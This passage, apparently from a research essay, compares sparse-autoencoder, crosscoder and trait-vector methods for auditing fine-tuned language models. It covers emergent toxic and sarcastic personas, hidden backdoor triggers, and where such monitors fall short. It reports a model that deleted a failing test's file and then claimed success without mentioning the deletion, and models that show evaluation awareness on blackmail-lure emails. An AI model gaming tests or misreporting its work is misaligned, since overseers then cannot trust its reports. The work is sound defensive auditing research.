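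They rely mainly on two lines of earlier work. In one, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as headlines, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as reader engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly, topic modelling or counting phrases, and raters found the hypotheses more helpful. In the other, Anthropic researchers studied how a model writes rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the next line, which would end with that word. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

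Their explanation is that unreliable latents can still be useful for discovery. A detector makes an error every time its latent misfires, but in discovery the latent only has to give researchers an idea, which they can check without it, for instance by labelling the headlines themselves. A bad idea only wastes the time spent checking it.

The argument only partly applies to audits, because the headline researchers had a number to predict and an auditor looking for unknown harm does not. The auditor does know whether each activation came from the base or the fine-tuned model, so a dictionary can find latents that differ between the two, but that label doesn't show which differences are harmful. Vetter and colleagues found that most of the 200 latents with the largest changes had nothing to do with alignment, even after subtracting a harmless fine-tune.

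Peng and colleagues show that SAEs beat other ways of generating hypotheses about text, but dictionaries have done less well against the different methods they compete with in model comparison. Kempf and colleagues found that a language model describing pairs of answers was about as accurate as an SAE, and the activation difference lens roughly matched the Delta-Crosscoder on most of Kassem and colleagues' model organisms. The distinction between known and unknown concepts is therefore a good reason to prefer a dictionary to a list of traits when nobody can name the change, but not yet a reason to prefer it to other kinds of open search.

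Peng and colleagues mention a more basic objection, that the most important problems may all involve known concepts. Many of the worst outcomes in an audit do have names, such as deception and power-seeking. But the sarcasm latents in GPT-4o suggest that a named harm can arise through concepts that nobody would list.

### A search without the misalignment prompts

In their main search, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used 44 prompts that bring out misaligned answers, so they already knew what they were looking for. They call this an unfair advantage and also tried the ranking step without those prompts. For each of nine bad datasets (insecure code and obviously wrong advice in eight domains), they ran 100 random training examples through the original GPT-4o and the fine-tuned model. They ranked all 2.1 million latents by how much their activation increased, averaged over the nine datasets.

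| Latent | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| Toxic persona | 58 |
| Sarcastic advice | 73 |
| Scathing review | 316 |
| Understatement | 322 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
| "What not to do" | 795 |
| Conflict in fiction | Below 1,000 |
| First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

The four latents that matter most all ranked in the top 100 of about 2.1 million. A person could read 100 descriptions in an afternoon, and "toxic persona" would probably stand out. The sarcasm latents might not, since an auditor could easily mistake sarcasm for a harmless change of tone.

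Wang and colleagues stopped before the steering step, which requires grading answers for a known misbehaviour, and they say they don't know how an unsupervised version would perform. Such a version could steer with each of the 100 latents and ask a language model to describe whatever changed, much as Kempf and colleagues' simpler method describes pairs of answers. That would take far fewer answers than steering with 1,000 latents, but someone would still have to decide which of the described changes were harmful.

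Averaging over nine datasets may also make the result look easier to repeat than it is. A normal audit has one dataset, and latents for its subject, such as car maintenance, could rank above the persona latents. Outside auditors usually don't have the fine-tuning data.

### What a crosscoder found between unrelated models

The clearest unexpected discovery comes from a comparison of models with different architectures. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a variant they call a dedicated feature crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. It forces the latents for each single model to have no direction in the other model, whereas an ordinary crosscoder only tends towards this.

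Researchers used a crosscoder to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a Qwen model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further. Based on earlier research, they expected ideological differences, and the crosscoder found latents for Chinese Communist Party positions in both Qwen models and for American exceptionalism in Llama. It also found a latent in gpt-oss-20b that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not expected.

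They checked the latent's effect by steering. Subtracting the latent made the model attempt text it would otherwise have refused to produce. Most of this text was made up, so the latent controls refusal rather than access to memorised works. Adding the latent made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

To check that the latent belonged to one model only, they used a method that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version. Claude 4.1 Opus rated the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. The copyright latent scored 5, the maximum, so its effect did not carry over to the other model. This does not show that the other model lacks the concept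 of copyright, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make the same point about their political latents.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found these examples by filtering the latents' automatic descriptions for anything potentially concerning, so the search could miss changes whose descriptions didn't seem concerning. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but generally with more false alarms. They think finding more of these concepts is worth the extra false alarms in a safety audit.

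The main weakness here is that the copyright latent came from comparing two unrelated models. The paper reports that the method can struggle in preliminary experiments on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Unrelated models differ in many large ways, while a fine-tuned model may differ from its base in one small way, which is the case the Delta-Crosscoder was built for. The result therefore shows that a dictionary can find a difference nobody suspected, but not that this design would do so in an ordinary audit of a fine-tuned model.

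### Rare triggers

None of these searches can find a triggered behaviour in text that never sets it off. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary text in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 115 random prompts contains it is

$$1 - 0.999^{115} \approx 11\%$$

It is almost certain to appear in 10,000 texts, the number used in the activation difference lens. But if whoever planted the trigger picked a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, more text doesn't help. Nghiem and colleagues exclude deliberately hidden triggers from the guarantees of their evaluation.

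An average can hide a change even when the text contains the trigger. If a latent that used to score 0 on every token now scores 20 on one token in 100,000, its average rises by only 0.0002, but its highest score rises by 20. Soubki and colleagues score each answer by a latent's highest value on any token, and an auditor could rank latents by the change in that value. This ranking would be noisier, since a single odd token can produce a high score, so the auditor would need to run both models on the same texts. In principle, an auditor could also compare the largest projection onto a trait vector on any prompt, but a trigger for insecure code might not resemble any listed trait.

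The successful searches for triggers used data that already contained the trigger. Kumar's difference SAEs picked out a trigger that was present in 500 of the 2,500 test prompts. Bricken and colleagues continued training their dictionary on text mixed with 1% fine-tuning examples. Both results show that a dictionary can isolate a trigger in the data without anyone pointing it out, which is useful to a developer who still has the fine-tuning data.

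Without that data, only the weights are certain to reflect the trigger. Amjith and colleagues scored words by how strongly a LoRA update writes along their directions, which requires no text. This would probably work better for a concept with its own word, such as "poison", than for a habit that no single word describes. SVD truncation doesn't need the trigger either, but it did badly on AuditBench behaviours that depend on context.

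### Changes that no answer shows

Comparing models' answers cannot reveal a change that does not appear in those answers. For this reason, Kempf and colleagues' two methods missed a Gemma model's assumption that its user is female. Activations can reveal such changes. For example, GPT-4o's toxic persona latent revealed one in the models trained on 5% bad data.

A calibrated monitor loses some of this advantage. Nghiem and colleagues fit their forests to the percentage of misaligned answers. If the calibration data includes a run whose readings changed but whose answers stayed aligned, the forest learns to treat that change as safe. An auditor worried about hidden changes should look at the raw readings as well as the prediction.

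The best-known case from a commercial model is Claude Sonnet 4.5's growing evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition of tests. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that this recognition influenced some of the model's alignment-relevant behaviour even when the model did not mention it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* names two of the representations that grew stronger, "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Both became active on emails designed to lure the model into blackmail.

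According to the card, the features accounted for a small part of the variation in whether the model behaved badly on a given attempt. Sonnet 4.5 did at least about as well as earlier Claude models even when the researchers suppressed its internal signs of test awareness. Anthropic also notes that the effect could occur without strategic deception, since noticing a test might remind the model of its ethical principles.

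Researchers already had a name for evaluation awareness, so an auditor could have built a vector for it. An auditor would have been less likely to put "fake or suspicious content" on a list of dangerous traits. Comparing features between training stages therefore found something that a short list probably would have missed, though the finding was related to a concern researchers already had.

A dictionary can also miss a hidden state entirely. In its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a coding task in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that deleting a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion, and it never mentioned being graded.

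Anthropic examined the activations with an SAE and a tool the card calls AV, which explains activations in words. On about 10% of the tokens, AV's explanations mentioned a grader, including the worry that "grading will check this". The SAE had a latent for knowingly breaking rules, which was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no sign of grader awareness in the SAE's latents. Anthropic is inclined to believe AV's explanations because there were so many of them, and suspects that its SAE may be too small to have learned a latent for grader awareness.

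This study examined one model's activations and did not compare training stages. It still matters for dictionary diffing, which cannot detect an increase in a latent that the dictionary lacks. The written explanations could be wrong, since nobody knows for certain what the model was representing. But if they are right, even a leading developer's dictionary lacked the concept its auditors most needed.

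### Using trait vectors and dictionaries together

The two methods capture different things, which is a reason to use both. Jiralerspong and Bricken built vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination in Llama and compared them with all 131,072 latents of their crosscoder. The closest latents had cosine similarities of only 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26 with the trait vectors. These are well above chance, but even the best match accounts for just 14% of its trait vector's squared length. In a ranking of single latents, a rise in sycophancy could easily be spread over many entries, none of them labeled sycophancy, while a sycophancy vector would measure it as one number.

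A latent found by a search can also become a trait vector. Its direction already has the right form, so the auditor can project later activation shifts onto it without running the dictionary again. Wang and colleagues did something close to this when they read the toxic persona latent in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, although they had selected it for its effect on different models.

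A better option is for the auditor to use the latent only to identify the concept. If the latent represents sarcastic advice, for example, the auditor can write contrasting prompts for sarcastic and sincere advice and build a trait vector from them in the usual way. Vectors of this kind were also better detectors than dictionary latents in AxBench. This follows Peng and colleagues' division of labour, in which the dictionary finds the concept and a simpler method tracks it. As the auditor's list of trait vectors grows, fewer changes will be unanticipated.

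An auditor can also apply a dictionary to the part of a shift that trait vectors leave unexplained, where an unknown change stands out more because the known trait has been removed. In the three-dimensional example at the start, the shift was $(3, 0, 4)$ and the trait vector was $(1, 0, 0)$, which left $(0, 0, 4)$. A dictionary latent along $(0, 0, 1)$ would account for all of this remainder, compared with 64% of the squared length of the original shift.

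But subtraction can also hide a concept. The other latent in the example pointed along $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and accounted for the entire shift. Its reading on the remainder is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, so it accounts for only 64% of the remainder's squared length. Subtraction removed the part of the concept that overlaps with the trait, and the part left over matches the latent less closely than the whole shift did.

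It may be safer to run the dictionary on both models' full activations and use the trait vectors only to sort the results. For each latent that changed, the auditor can calculate how much of its direction lies outside the listed traits. The result is 0% for a latent along $(1, 0, 0)$, 64% for $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and 100% for $(0, 0, 1)$. Latents near 0% repeat what the trait readings already showed and can go to the bottom of the list. Using full activations also avoids giving an SAE a remainder like $(0, 0, 4)$, which is very unlike the activations it was trained on. The same mismatch inflated Prasanth K's reconstruction errors.

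An auditor could also use the size of the remainder to decide whether a dictionary search is worth running, since the readings for named traits take almost no compute. But harmless training leaves a remainder too. The careful sports stories moved Llama 72% as far as the reckless ones did, so the auditor would first need to know how large the remainder usually is after ordinary fine-tuning.

*SAE on activation differences* comes closest to testing this step. It trained a dictionary on the whole difference between two models without first removing any named directions, so it leaves open whether removing them would help. A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could fine-tune a model on bad advice that also contains an unrelated habit, such as always recommending the same brand, then remove the directions for the usual harmful traits and check whether the latent for the habit moves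 up the ranking.
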